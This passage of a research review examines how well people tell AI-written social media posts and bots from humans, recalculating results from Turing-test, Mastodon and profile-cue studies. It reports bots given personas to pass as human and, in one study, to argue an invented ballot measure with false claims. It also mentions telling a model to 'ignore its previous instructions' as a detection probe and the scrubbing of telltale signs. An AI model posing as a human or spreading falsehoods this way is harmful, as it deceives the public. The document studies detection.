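Jones and Bergen set the pass mark at 50%, where the questioner does no better than guessing. A pass mark of 30% is only slightly above the score of ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that they included as a check. Participants mistook ELIZA for the human in 23% of the five-minute games, and those hired online did so in 27%.

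Neither GPT-4o nor Llama reached 50% in the thread experiment, but both were hard for many people to spot.

A thread experiment also differs from Turing's test because readers can't ask questions. Jones found in a separate study that people who only read transcripts of such tests judged about as well as those who had asked the questions, so this difference may matter less than it seems. But those transcripts include the questioners' attempts to expose the machine, which are rare in ordinary Reddit threads. Jones and Bergen's participants were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the other side to ignore its previous instructions, although the people who tried this may have been better judges.

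### How much help the model gets

A model's instructions can change the result more than the choice of model. In Park and colleagues' experiment, removing the community's goal and rules from the prompt raised readers' accuracy from 59% to 79%. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 36% of the time when it had only basic instructions, and 73% of the time when it also had instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang.

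SimReddit gave every member a persona, while Bouleimen and colleagues deliberately kept their prompt simple. This difference may explain why GPT-3 did about as well in 2022 as much newer models did in 2025. Their 61% is a reasonable estimate of how well readers do against someone who puts little effort into prompting. Readers would probably do worse against someone more determined.

However, the models in the Collective Turing Test had unusual help in another respect. The researchers copied the pattern of replies and the length of each comment from a real thread, so the models never had to decide who would reply to whom or how much each person would write. Models often handle these decisions badly. For example, *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a real thread about a streaming service's sign-in problems with a simulated one. In the simulated thread, nearly everyone blames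 the app in similar words, the comments are almost equally long, and nobody replies to anyone else. In the real thread, one person offers a workaround, another points out that casting from a phone lowers the picture quality, and a third tells everyone to buy their own subscription.

Yu and colleagues built a system that studies a real thread and plans a similar one before writing any comments. They report that 436 annotators did not distinguish its threads from real ones in 78.7% of pairs. This figure can't be compared with the 39% from the Collective Turing Test because it probably includes pairs where annotators couldn't decide. If they had been forced to choose every time, guessing would have produced about 50% errors.

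Each thread in these comparisons was written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, apart from any stray AI comments in the Reddit data. On a real platform, a bot usually joins a conversation that people have already started. It can copy their topic and tone, but it also has to respond to their replies.

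## Experiments in test networks where bots and people mix

In a test network, researchers run a small social media platform and let bots and volunteers talk to each other for a few minutes to several days. The researchers know exactly which accounts are bots, which is rarely possible on a real platform. Unlike readers of a finished thread, volunteers can question an account and watch what it writes next. In the best-known of these experiments, participants were right 42% of the time. Despite that score, they had a weak but real ability to pick out bots, which people who only read the same conversations afterwards didn't seem to have.

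### Bots before language models

Bots fooled people well before language models wrote their posts. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) reports that hundreds of tech-savvy social media users could tell newer bots from legitimate accounts only 24% of the time. If this means they caught 24% of the bots, the result is close to the hit rates in the next experiment. But judging how well they told the two apart would also require knowing how often they mistook legitimate accounts for bots.

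Kenny et al. (2022), in *Duped by Bots*, used signal detection theory to measure how well people tell bots from humans and whether they lean toward one answer. In September 2020, they showed 113 Americans the profiles of 50 real Twitter accounts, each with a picture, description, follower numbers, joining date and one tweet. Nobody knew for certain which accounts were bots, so the researchers used two automatic detectors to pick accounts ranging from almost certainly human to almost certainly a bot.

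Participants were modestly able to tell bots from people, and they leaned strongly towards answering "human". Under the researchers' statistical model, an average participant would answer "human" for 76% of accounts that were certainly human and 63% of those that were certainly bots, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4 (calculated from the published coefficients). Any mistakes by the two detectors would make participants look worse at telling them apart than they were.

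People who reported more experience with social media were worse at telling bots from people, perhaps because heavy users grow confident without finding out when they are wrong. Participants were also readier to answer "bot" when an account's politics differed from their own. It is unclear whether they were better at telling bots from people among such accounts, because the paper's abstract reports that they were and its discussion reports the reverse. *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training* (Kenny et al., 2023) reports a later experiment in which informative help improved detection but a warning alone did not.

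### Four days on a private Mastodon server

For *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic and colleagues wrote ten personas, most of them modelled on fake or disputed accounts that had played a part in politics. One, a freelance journalist who joked about pop stars and punctuation, was based on "Jenna Abrams", an invention of Russian intelligence. Another was a seven-year-old Syrian girl who wrote about the war in an oddly polished style. The researchers ran each persona on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, for a total of 30 bots.

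The human participants were students at the University of Notre Dame, who each played one of the same ten personas. Twice a day, the researchers posted a news item on world politics, taken from outlets that ranged from the far left to the far right. Students had to reply within two hours and then respond to other people's replies with questions or counterarguments. The bots also replied within two hours, and a quarter of them stayed in the discussion for longer in the first round, a tenth in the second and a twentieth in the third.

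Each of the three rounds lasted four days. Bots averaged about 29 replies each per round, compared with 13 per student (calculated from the published totals). Neither the students nor the bots were told how many bots there were, and the bots had no memory of earlier conversations.

After each round, students ticked suspected bots on a list of accounts and could reread the discussions on the server while doing so. The results come from 36 forms filled in by 26 people, because some students took part in two rounds.

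### Recalculating the 42%

Students classified 42% of the accounts correctly. *AI Among Us*, a University of Notre Dame article for the general public, gives the 58% they got wrong as its main figure.

The published figures don't include a false alarm rate, but they can be used to calculate one. Students ticked 22.8% of the GPT-4 bots on their lists. Of all the ticks on GPT-4 bots or human accounts, 67.8% were correct. So for every 100 GPT-4 bots, there were about 23 correct ticks and 11 wrong ones on human accounts. The published accuracy of 60.3% for GPT-4 implies that the lists had about 122 human accounts for every 100 GPT-4 bots. Students therefore wrongly ticked about 9% of the human accounts.

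The same steps for the other two models also give 9%, as they should, because the human accounts were the same.

| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate (calculated) | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23% | 9% | 0.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 25% | 9% | 0.7 |
| Claude 2 | 21% | 9% | 0.5 |

The calculation fits the survey's design, in which a list had five bots from each model and about six human accounts. With 15 bots and six people on the list, these rates give 42% correct answers, and missed bots make up 55% of all answers. Both numbers match the overall results that Radivojevic and colleagues published. They call the 55% a "false negative rate", but that term usually means the share of bots that people miss, which was about 77%.

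Students ticked bots two and a half times as often as people. Across the three models, d′ was about 0.6, the same as for the example reader at the start of this report. If all the answers were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from 0.3 to 0.9, but the real uncertainty is larger because 26 people judged the same few accounts. Even so, the students probably had some ability to tell bots from people.

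The students averaged 42% because they ticked so few boxes. An empty form would have scored 29%, and one with every box ticked would have scored 71%. The average form had about four ticks, usually three or four right and at most one wrong. Starting from 29%, each correct tick added almost five points and each wrong one subtracted as many, which brings the average to 42%. A student with the same ability but no bias towards either answer would have scored about 62%.

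The students' caution was reasonable, because nobody had told them that most of the accounts were bots. Someone who expects three or four bots on a list will probably stop after ticking that many. When students did tick an account, it was a bot about 86% of the time.

Accuracy was about 60% for each model but 42% overall because each model's figure compares only that model's bots with all the human accounts. Bots then make up 45% of the accounts instead of 71%, so leaving a box empty is less often a mistake. The differences between models are too small to rank them, since the highest and lowest hit rates are about seven ticks apart.

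### Why some personas passed more easily

The persona made a much bigger difference than the model. Radivojevic and colleagues compare personas by their F1 score, which combines the hit rate with *precision*, the share of ticked accounts that really were bots:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate ÷ (precision + hit rate)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It doesn't count the people whom students correctly left unticked, so it doesn't measure their ability to tell bots from people. On a list with 15 bots and six people, ticking every account gives an F1 of 83%, while the students' answers give about 36%.

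The highest F1 for a persona was 59%, which requires a hit rate of at least 42%. Two personas shared the lowest F1, 13%, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 7% if nearly all the ticks were correct, and not much more if half were wrong. So students caught the most conspicuous persona perhaps six times as often as either of the two least conspicuous ones.

The conspicuous persona was an influential, upbeat account that tried to interest young voters with humorous posts. The two that escaped notice were the journalist modelled on Jenna Abrams and a young woman with strong views on politics and the environment. The researchers had told both the journalist and the conspicuous persona not to use hashtags, so hashtags alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps the models of 2023 wrote humour and relentless optimism less convincingly than opinions about climate policy.

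Radivojevic and colleagues point out that the accounts behind the two inconspicuous personas had spread misinformation successfully, and suggest that such personas may also be good at hiding that they are bots. The conspicuous persona is a problem for this idea because it was also based on a successful deception. Its models were "John Barron" and "John Miller", the false names Donald Trump used when he talked up his wealth, and the researchers credit that deception with getting him onto the Forbes rich list.

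The gap is probably too wide to be due to chance alone. If the lists were balanced, students made about 54 judgments of bots for each persona, and the hit rates of ten equally convincing personas would typically range from about 14% to 31% by chance. But those 54 judgments cover only a handful of accounts. If one bot posted something absurd, most of the students in its round could have ticked it, raising the hit rate for its persona.

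### The same threads read by outsiders

In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic and colleagues showed 1,095 outsiders the first five replies from two of the 24 Mastodon threads and asked them to click on the bots' replies. Accuracy was again 42%. The researchers call this agreement surprisingly close, but note that the errors were distributed differently.

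| Share of all answers | Students who took part | Outside readers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42% | 42% |
| Bots missed | 55% | 49% |
| People taken for bots | 3% | 9% |

The last row comes from subtraction. The difference between 3% and 9% looks small, but it changes the result completely.

It isn't clear how many of the first five replies came from bots, so the readers' hit rate and false alarm rate can't be worked out directly. It is still possible to show that they had no measurable ability. Call the unknown share of bots b. Then the two kinds of error are:

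b × (1 − hit rate) = 0.49

(1 − b) × false alarm rate = 0.09

Each value of b gives one pair of rates.

| Bots among the replies | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 23% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 39% | 45% |
| 85% | 42% | 60% |

The hit rate and the false alarm rate are equal when 70% of the replies come from bots, and for any other share the false alarm rate is higher. So whatever the mix was, readers were no more likely to click on a bot's reply than on a person's. Because the published figures are rounded, the hit rate could have been up to three percentage points higher than the false alarm rate, a d′ of less than 0.1. If the first five replies had the same mix as the whole collection (85% from bots), readers would have suspected the students considerably more often than the bots.

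This calculation treats the published "false negative rate of 49%" as a share of all answers, as the earlier paper does. If the rate meant that readers missed 49% of the bots, an overall accuracy of 42% would require them to have mistaken more than half of the human replies for bots. That would contradict the researchers' finding that readers leaned towards "human".

Only 54 of the 1,095 readers classified all five replies in a thread correctly, and two of them did so in both threads. Someone with a 42% chance of being right on each reply would get all five right about once in 77 attempts. At that rate, the readers would have produced about 28 perfect threads. The actual number was about twice that, but this could have happened without any readers being unusually skilled. Some threads may have had an easier mix of replies, and a reader who marked every reply as a bot would get a perfect score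 whenever all five came from bots.

### Whether it helps to take part

Unlike the outside readers, the students could tell bots from people to some extent. Talking to a bot may make it easier to identify, but the two groups differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show this.

The students judged whole accounts, while the outsiders judged single replies. A bot had written about 29 replies by the end of a round, so students had far more text to judge, even if they never wrote to it. Suppose each reply gives a d′ of 0.1, which is hardly more than rounding could hide. If the evidence in each reply were independent, 29 replies would give a combined d′ of about 0.5, close to the students' result. Replies from one bot aren't independent, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, the longer record could explain much of the difference between the groups, even if interaction had no effect.

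The outsiders also saw only the first five replies in each discussion. These would mostly have been reactions to the news item, since there was little to argue with yet. If bots are easier to spot when someone contradicts them, the evidence would have been in later replies, which the outsiders didn't see.

The students and the outsiders also differed in background and preparation. More than half of the students' forms came from computer science and engineering students. The students had just spent four days on the server and had read a persona prompt. Every persona ran on three bots, so they could have recognised their own instructions in someone else's posts. The outsiders were paid volunteers from an online panel. More than a third were over 55, and they typically finished the survey in six minutes. A fair test would randomly assign people from one group to take part or only to read, then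 ask everyone about the same accounts.

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment in a larger network on DartPost, a platform built for research. The network had 80 bots and 225 recruits, 86 of whom were active. A system decided when the bots would post, like or follow. It was trained with rewards for winning followers and changing opinions, and penalties when an automatic detector suspended a bot. The experiment therefore tests whether people notice a bot's behaviour, and it isn't evidence about text from language models.

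Participants who directed more of their likes and follows at bots were better at detecting them. La Gatta and colleagues think that active contact teaches people how bots behave. A simpler explanation is that people whose contacts are mostly bots will mostly report bots, because those are the accounts that come to mind. Their reports would look more accurate even if they had learned nothing. Participants also didn't improve as the days passed, which is hard to reconcile with learning from contact.

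Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots during the five days, but some of those bots may have hardly posted. Each of the four campaigns started with only five active bots and kept 15 in reserve, to be switched on when the detector suspended others. Most of the 225 human accounts belonged to people who never became active, so leaving those accounts unreported is not evidence that users could tell humans from bots.

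Reports were more reliable when several people agreed. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those with two reports and 86% of those with four. Only seven accounts had exactly four reports, so the last figure is rough.

### A fictional ballot measure in California

The bots in *Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) had access to earlier exchanges, unlike the Notre Dame bots, which had no access to what they had written the day before. In March and April 2024, the team at the University of Southern California invited students to a private Mastodon server to discuss "Proposition 86", an invented ballot measure that would ban children under 13 from social media. In a typical session, students spent 20 minutes there with five bots running on GPT-4 Turbo and five members of the research team.

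Each bot had a persona of about 100 words. Before acting, it read roughly the last 30 posts and any messages addressed to it. Then, in a "think" step, the model reviewed the conversation and decided whether it had anything to add. The researchers also had the bots write in a casual social media style, often without capital letters.

The bots argued against the proposition using five false claims, for example that it would create a national database of social media users. They adapted these claims to what people had just written. When one participant argued that young children shouldn't be on social media every day, a bot called Avery answered with a backstory nobody had written for it: "social media is where i found my people". It later defended people who find it hard to make friends in person.

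Doshi and colleagues report that the students showed no awareness of the bots, either in their live comments or in surveys. Those who tried to identify the bots afterwards were mostly wrong. The paper gives no hit rate or false alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated from it. It also doesn't give the number of students, though the researchers call the sample small and the findings preliminary.

The result is more striking because anyone who suspected that there were bots could have identified them by the side each account took. All five bots opposed the proposition, and all five researchers supported it using only true statements. The bots also never stayed on another subject for long, which the researchers found "a bit robotic" when they read the transcripts. The students apparently either missed both patterns or saw nothing strange in them, perhaps because people often repeat the same few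 points in political arguments.

The demonstration is probably better evidence of whether people suspect bots than of whether they can detect them. Notre Dame's students knew there were bots and spent four days among them. The California students had 20 minutes and a topic to debate, and few seem to have thought to ask who was human. The researchers did find that when someone abruptly switched to another language, the bots switched too without remarking on it, which a suspicious user could have used to identify them.

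### Experiments since 2025

Most test networks lack a bot-free control group, but the experiment in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) had one. Participants in the treatment group shared a network with an LLM bot with accurate beliefs and could choose whom to follow. Afterwards, 51% of them reported interacting with a bot, compared with 22% of the control group.

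If these figures are treated as a hit rate and a false alarm rate, they give a d′ of about 0.8 (calculated here). This is slightly higher than at Notre Dame, but the task was easier because participants only had to sense that a bot was there, not say which account it was. Since 22% of people with no bot in their network believed they had met one, a survey that asks social media users whether they have come across bots will collect many false alarms along with the real encounters.

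How a bot behaves may matter as much as how it writes. In *SimSpark* (2025), a simulation of social media, 75 young people from a university community tried to tell simulated users from real ones. Each of three groups of 25 faced a different kind of simulated user. Participants had trouble recognising the regular version, but the other two behaved in socially odd ways and were easier to recognise. The differences in error rates only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.034 and p = 0.048), so the study needs repeating with more people.

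*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes an experiment in which 17 people and 19 LLMs held timed discussions in mixed groups. Every participant, including the LLMs, tried to tell which of the others were human. Participants still sometimes mistook people for LLMs and LLMs for people. The experiment can show that such mistakes happen with recent models, but 17 human participants are too few to give a precise rate.

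These experiments differ in what participants were asked, how long they had and what the bots were doing, so a higher d′ in 2025 than in 2024 doesn't mean that people are getting better at spotting bots or that bots are getting worse at passing as human.

### What was artificial about these networks

The Notre Dame students were playing a part and may have sounded less human than ordinary users. They seldom took each other for bots, but they ticked so few boxes that this isn't very reassuring. The outside readers were more easily misled. Missed bots alone made up 49% of their answers, so at least 49% of the replies must have come from bots, which means readers flagged at least 18% of the human replies. Radivojevic and colleagues suggest letting people write as themselves in future experiments.

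The bots' lack of memory probably helped the students identify them. A bot that can't recall its earlier posts may contradict them, and students could look back through an account's replies while filling in the survey. Bots with memory, like those in California, would be less likely to contradict themselves. The models also dated from 2023 and early 2024. Newer ones may be harder to detect, although in the earlier experiments with single posts, a more capable model wasn't always more convincing.

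It's harder to guess how profiles would have changed the results for the bare Notre Dame accounts. Participants in the experiment by Kenny et al. saw real Twitter profiles, and their d′ was still only about 0.4. A profile gives readers more to check, but it also gives the bot's operator more ways to make the bot look human.

The mix of accounts was also unusual. The server had 30 bots and about 12 students, so most replies a student received came from bots, and there was little ordinary human conversation to compare them with. Nobody on these servers had known another account for more than four or five days.

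## The cues readers rely on

Readers who don't know an account have to judge it largely by its writing, and many look for the same features, such as a mention of family, a spelling mistake or a stiff phrase. A *cue* is any feature that readers take as a sign of human or AI authorship. Researchers can ask readers which cues they use, or infer the cues from readers' answers. The two methods sometimes give different results, and neither shows whether a cue is reliable. To test that, researchers have to count how often the feature occurs in human and in AI text.

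Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) did all three in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They used profile texts, in which people introduce themselves to strangers, so their results don't apply directly to posts.

### Profiles from three websites

The researchers collected real profiles of Airbnb hosts, OkCupid users looking for a partner and Guru freelancers looking for work. They trained language models further on each site's texts and had them write new profiles. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, for Airbnb and a version of GPT-3 for the other two sites. The Airbnb texts had 30 to 60 words and the others 60 to 90.

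About 4,000 people took part in three main experiments, one for each site, and about 600 more in three follow-up experiments. In the main experiments, each participant read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them written by a model, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

Accuracy was between 50% and 52% in every experiment and condition. Some participants in the dating experiment could earn a $3 bonus by getting at least nine of 12 profiles right, but they did about as well as the others (51.6% against 51.4%). Some participants in the job experiment learned after every answer whether it was correct, and this didn't help much either (51.2% with feedback, 50.3% without).

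Participants called 54% of the profiles human. The researchers counted every other answer, including "not sure", as suspicion of AI. These figures and the overall accuracy of 51.7% imply that participants suspected about 48% of the AI profiles and about 44% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.1 (all calculated here). With more than 50,000 judgments, this difference is unlikely to be luck, but it is too small to help a reader.

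### What swayed readers and what gave the AI away

To find out what participants were reacting to, Jakesch and colleagues measured about 180 features of the profiles, such as the share of words about family or the past. Software could count most of them. For three features, they asked a separate group of 1,300 people whether a profile seemed nonsensical or repetitive, or had grammatical problems. This group didn't have to say who had written the profiles.

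The researchers then narrowed the list to 15 features and fitted two statistical models, one to predict whether participants would suspect a profile of being AI-generated and the other to predict whether it really was. A feature that pointed towards AI in both models was a good cue, while one that pointed towards AI in one and towards humans in the other misled readers who relied on it.

The table gives odds ratios for 12 of the features. A ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with AI (or with suspicion of AI), and a ratio below 1 means it was associated with humans.

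| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as | Odds ratio for suspicion | Odds ratio for real AI text | What it really indicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | 1.11 | 1.23 | AI |
| Repetition | AI | 1.08 | 1.47 | AI |
| Conversational words | Human | 0.95 | 0.90 | Human |
| Grammar errors | AI | 1.05 | 0.85 | Human |
| Rare phrases (unusual word pairs) | AI | 1.04 | 0.67 | Human |
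| Long words | AI | 1.03 | 0.78 | Human |
| Contractions ("I'm", "don't") | Human | 0.95 | 1.13 | AI |
| First-person pronouns | Human | 0.93 | 0.99 | No clear link |
| Family words | Human | 0.91 | 1.01 | No clear link |
| Past events | Human | 0.94 | 1.00 | No clear link |
| Greater length | Human | 0.90 | 1.08 | No clear link |
| Second-person pronouns | AI | 1.06 | 0.97 | No clear link |

Rare phrases misled readers the most. Readers took unusual word pairs as a sign of AI, but these pairs came more often from people, which makes some sense because a language model builds text out of likely continuations. Readers also took grammar errors as a sign of AI, although the people who labelled the texts found errors in 19.6% of the human profiles and 14.8% of the AI ones.

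A feature with "no clear link" may still have been more common in one kind of text than the other. For first-person pronouns, the 95% interval runs from 0.87 to 1.12, which is consistent with a modest link in either direction.

Each cue had only a small influence. If the ratios refer to an increase of one standard deviation in the feature, as seems likely, an increase of that size in family words would lower the share of suspicious readers from 46% to about 44%. Readers were swayed slightly by many features at once rather than following a rule such as "anyone who mentions a grandmother is human".

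Jakesch and colleagues also tested a simple rule based on the useful cues. They labelled a profile as AI if at least one in three of the people checking it had found it nonsensical or repetitive, and were right 58.8% of the time. They conclude that participants could have been just as accurate by relying on these cues alone.

That is probably too optimistic for a single reader, because the rule combines the opinions of two or three people. On average, a single reader called 13.6% of the AI profiles nonsensical and 12.7% repetitive, compared with 9.6% and 7.1% of the human profiles. Even if no profile was both, someone who labeled only these profiles as AI would have been right about 55% of the time (calculated here). So the bad cues did make readers somewhat less accurate, but the profiles contained little that could help a single reader tell them apart.

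### How readers can agree and still be wrong

Agreement among readers shows that they share a cue, but the cue may have nothing to do with who wrote the text. Suppose every reader calls a profile human if it mentions family, and people and models mention family equally often. All the readers would give the same answer for every profile, but they would be right only half the time.

A similar but much weaker pattern appeared with the profiles. Jakesch and colleagues found only slightly more agreement between participants than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.07). Two participants who read the same profile would give the same answer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (calculated here). Participants' slight ability to tell the sources apart, with an accuracy of 51.7%, would produce a kappa of only about 0.001, so nearly all of the agreement came from features that, taken together,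 did not help them do so.

But a kappa of 0.07 is also close to zero, so shared cues explain only part of how participants answered. A statistical model based on the features predicted 57.6% of participants' answers correctly, compared with about 54% for always predicting "human". Individual answers depended mostly on personal taste, passing impressions or guesses.

The follow-up experiments tested whether the cues mattered in combination. Participants judged AI profiles that matched readers' expectations of human profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for real people's profiles and 51.6% for ordinary AI profiles. This gives a d′ of about −0.4 for telling the AI profiles that matched expectations from the real ones. If readers with that d′ had to choose which of two such profiles belonged to a real person, they would be right only about 40% of the time.

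These experiments provide better evidence than the table does that readers' assumptions affect their answers, because the researchers predicted the result before collecting the answers. But the experiments don't isolate any single cue. Profiles that mention family also tend to differ in other ways from those that don't, so the result doesn't show how much the family words contributed.

### What readers say they look for

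Halfway through the task, participants explained one of their judgments in their own words. The 2022 preprint of *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* describes how two researchers sorted a sample of 800 explanations. Participants mentioned content in 40% of these, grammar in 28% and tone in 24%. The most common single reason, given in 14%, was that a profile contained specific details, which participants took as a sign of a human writer. Another 10% mentioned a genuinely personal tone.

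Participants disagreed about what errors indicate. In 7% of the explanations, they cited errors as a sign of AI, presumably because they expected a machine to be clumsy. In 5%, they cited errors as a sign of a fallible human, and in another 3% they said that *good* grammar suggested a human. The overall effect would have been hard to predict from these explanations alone, but the statistical analysis shows that errors made participants slightly more likely to suspect AI.

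The explanations are also a poor guide to which cues mattered most. Only 4% mentioned first-person language, but the share of words such as "I" and "me" was among the features most strongly correlated with participants' answers (−0.21 with suspicion, against 0.03 with the true source). Only 2% mentioned repetition, the best sign of AI in the table. These figures may be low partly because each participant explained just one judgment and most profiles weren't repetitive. Participants may also have reacted to pronouns without noticing them.

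In the Notre Dame experiments, after four days on the private Mastodon server, students told Radivojevic and colleagues that they had suspected accounts whose replies had perfect grammar and kept the same rigid structure. They also mentioned unusual phrasing, word choices and analogies, too many emojis, and too many hashtags, although the instructions for several personas had restricted these. The researchers didn't check whether accounts with these features received more ticks, or whether the bots had more of them than the students did.

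Some of these features probably came from the instructions. The researchers had told every persona to connect world events to personal life through simple, relatable examples. A model that follows this instruction several times a day will produce many strained comparisons, such as one between a summit and a family dinner. The students had the same instructions for their characters but could ignore them when the results seemed silly. The complaint about analogies may therefore reflect this prompt more than AI writing in general.

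The outside readers of the same threads gave similar reasons. Radivojevic and colleagues ran the readers' answers through a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and had GPT-4o name the groups. One group was about emotion and personal feeling. The other was about language, with words such as "emojis", "hashtags", "grammar", "formal", "old" and "year".

A list of words doesn't show what people meant by them. "Emotion" could refer to too little feeling or to a gushing tone. GPT-4o interpreted "old" and "year" as references to how language has changed over time, and the researchers kept this interpretation in the group's name. A simpler explanation is that readers thought the seven-year-old Syrian girl, one of the ten personas, wrote too formally for her age. If so, they had noticed a mismatch between the writer and the writing, which is a more sensible cue than old-fashioned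 wording. The researchers compared a tenth of the answers with the program's topics and reported 94% agreement, but such broad topics would fit almost any remark about language.

These readers showed no measurable ability to identify the bots' replies, while the students had a weak but real ability to identify bot accounts. Both groups named emojis, hashtags and grammar, so naming these cues can't explain the difference. Participants in the Collective Turing Test gave much the same reasons, including formality and a lack of typos.

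The outside readers also felt less comfortable with the posts they believed came from bots. Radivojevic and colleagues connect this with the "uncanny valley", the idea that something almost human can seem more unsettling than something plainly artificial. If so, unease might itself be a cue. But readers rated their comfort with these posts after marking them as bot-written, so the belief that a machine wrote them may be enough to explain the unease.

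### From profiles to posts

First-person pronouns and family words were useless as cues, perhaps because nearly everyone who writes a profile says "I", and family and past jobs are obvious subjects. The models' extra training on thousands of such profiles may also have contributed, since they could learn from it to mention a husband or a home town about as often as people do. The same words could be informative in a different kind of text, or with a model that lacked this training.

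Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found this for the first person. They asked 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 whether certain actions were appropriate in 60 situations, and why. The situations ranged from buying a computer to pushing someone off a bridge to save five others. Between February and May 2024, another 230 people read a selection of these answers, about half AI-written, and earned five pence or cents for each one they correctly identified as human or AI.

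Participants were right 64% of the time with the older version, text-davinci-002, and 71% of the time with the newer text-davinci-003. These accuracies correspond to d′ values of at least 0.7 and 1.1, respectively (calculated here), far above the result for profiles.

Participants' judgments were linked to length, typos and first-person wording, and this time all three were good cues for telling AI answers from human ones. The models wrote longer answers than people did, rarely made mistakes and used the first person less. Two of the three cues had pointed the opposite way in the profile experiments.

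| Feature | Profiles: readers took it as | Profiles: really indicated | Moral answers: readers took it as | Moral answers: really indicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Human | No clear link | Human | Human |
| Greater length | Human | No clear link | AI | AI |
| Mistakes | AI (grammar errors) | Human | Human (typos) | Human |

ChatGPT may be one reason for the change. Jakesch and colleagues ran their main experiments before its release, when many people thought of machine writing as clumsy autocomplete. By 2024, participants were much more likely to have seen a chatbot produce long paragraphs without errors. The experiments can't confirm this explanation, because they also used different kinds of text, and typos aren't quite the same as grammar errors. But the comparison does show that an accurate list of readers' cues can go out of date in a couple of years.

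Garcia and colleagues also tried a version in which the older model's answers matched the human ones in length and number of typos. Accuracy fell to below 60% but stayed above chance. Length no longer influenced participants' judgments. Typos still did, although they no longer helped distinguish human answers from the model's. Answers with and without typos differed by 0.41 standard deviations in how often participants called them human, compared with 0.58 before. The researchers did not adjust first-person wording, and its influence was about the same as before (1.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.04).

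Participants kept relying on typos as a cue, which is the clearest sign in this study of a habit they already had. Nobody told them during the task whether they were right, so they couldn't discover that the cue had failed. Social media readers get little feedback either, since they usually don't find out when a bot has passed as human.

First-person wording deserves some caution for the same reason. It was a useful cue in moral answers because the models tended to discuss the principle while people said what they would do. But a bot with a persona can write about itself too. The bots on the Notre Dame server were told to draw on personal experience, and the bot in California that "found my people" on social media made up a past without being asked. A reader who trusts a post because the writer says "I" and tells a story would have trusted many of these bots.

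Of the cues that actually helped distinguish AI-written profiles from human ones, nonsense has probably lost the most usefulness. The gap in nonsensical content was largest for the Airbnb texts, which GPT-2 wrote, and newer models seldom write short texts that make no sense. The gap in grammar errors was larger with GPT-3 than with GPT-2. If that pattern has continued, a mistake is now better evidence of a human writer than it was then, unless the model was asked to make mistakes.

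Repetition has a better chance of remaining useful, but mostly across several posts, as in the British election experiments.

The kind of text clearly affects how much readers can notice. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024) report 76% accuracy for short texts written for an online study. Social media posts range from personal introductions that resemble the profiles to arguments that resemble the moral answers, so neither result represents all of them.

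### Stock words and em dashes

People who discuss AI writing online now often share newer signs of it. The best known are the em dash (a long dash) and stock words such as "delve". These signs are easy to remember and pass on because they are more specific than "too formal".

Some experimental evidence suggests that readers associate certain stock words with AI. Garcia and colleagues trained a program to predict from the words in an answer whether a participant would call it AI, then estimated how much each word contributed. "Appropriate", "additionally" and "reason" all made a prediction of AI more likely. The same words also helped a program identify the answers that were actually AI-written, so participants' suspicions were justified in this case.

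The word "appropriate" came from the task. The question asked whether an action was appropriate, and the models tended to repeat the question at the start of their answers. "Additionally" is more likely to be a general habit. But a word that predicts suspicion isn't necessarily what made the reader suspicious. The models' answers were longer, which gave them more room to add a point with "additionally". To test the effect of the word itself, researchers would have to show different people the same text with and without it.

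When the answers no longer differed in length and typos, participants tended to attribute those with words such as "save" and "sacrificing" to AI. This was a good cue because the models did use these words more, though participants may have relied on it for the wrong reason. Garcia and colleagues think participants expected machines to weigh harms against benefits. But the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several others, and text-davinci-003 was less willing in the most personal dilemmas.

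Neither this study nor the Notre Dame experiments tested em dashes. A test would have to measure whether a dash makes readers more suspicious of an otherwise identical post, and how often dashes occur in human and AI posts on the platform in question. The dash's popularity as a sign of AI writing suggests that it does make some readers more suspicious. But that popularity is weak evidence of how often dashes occur in each kind of post, since people also agreed about family words.

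A sign that is far more common in AI posts can still mislead readers when few posts are AI-written. Suppose that 5% of all posts are AI-written, and that 30% of AI posts and 5% of human posts contain an em dash (all three numbers are invented). Among 1,000 posts, 15 of the 50 AI posts and about 48 of the 950 human posts have a dash. Although the dash is six times as common in AI posts, people wrote about three out of four of the posts that contain one.

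A sign of AI writing tends to become less reliable once it is well known. Developers can train a model to avoid it, and people posting AI text can delete a telltale dash or word. Meanwhile, some people will pick up phrases from the AI text they read, and others who have always liked dashes will keep using them. People whose normal style matches the signs readers currently look for are the most likely to be falsely accused.

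### Giving AI an accent

Jakesch and colleagues argue that developers could make AI writing easier to recognise, as an alternative to training readers to spot it. They propose "AI accents", distinctive ways of writing that readers would associate with machines. AI systems would also avoid language that readers wrongly take as a sign of a human author, including informal and colloquial wording.

The argument for giving AI-written text an accent starts from the problems with notices. A law can require a company to disclose that a text is AI-generated, but it would be absurd to attach a notice to every message someone wrote with autocorrect or a translation tool, and research shows that users largely ignore notices. An accent is part of the text itself, so it would reach readers without interrupting them. If it matched what they already expect from a machine, they wouldn't need training.

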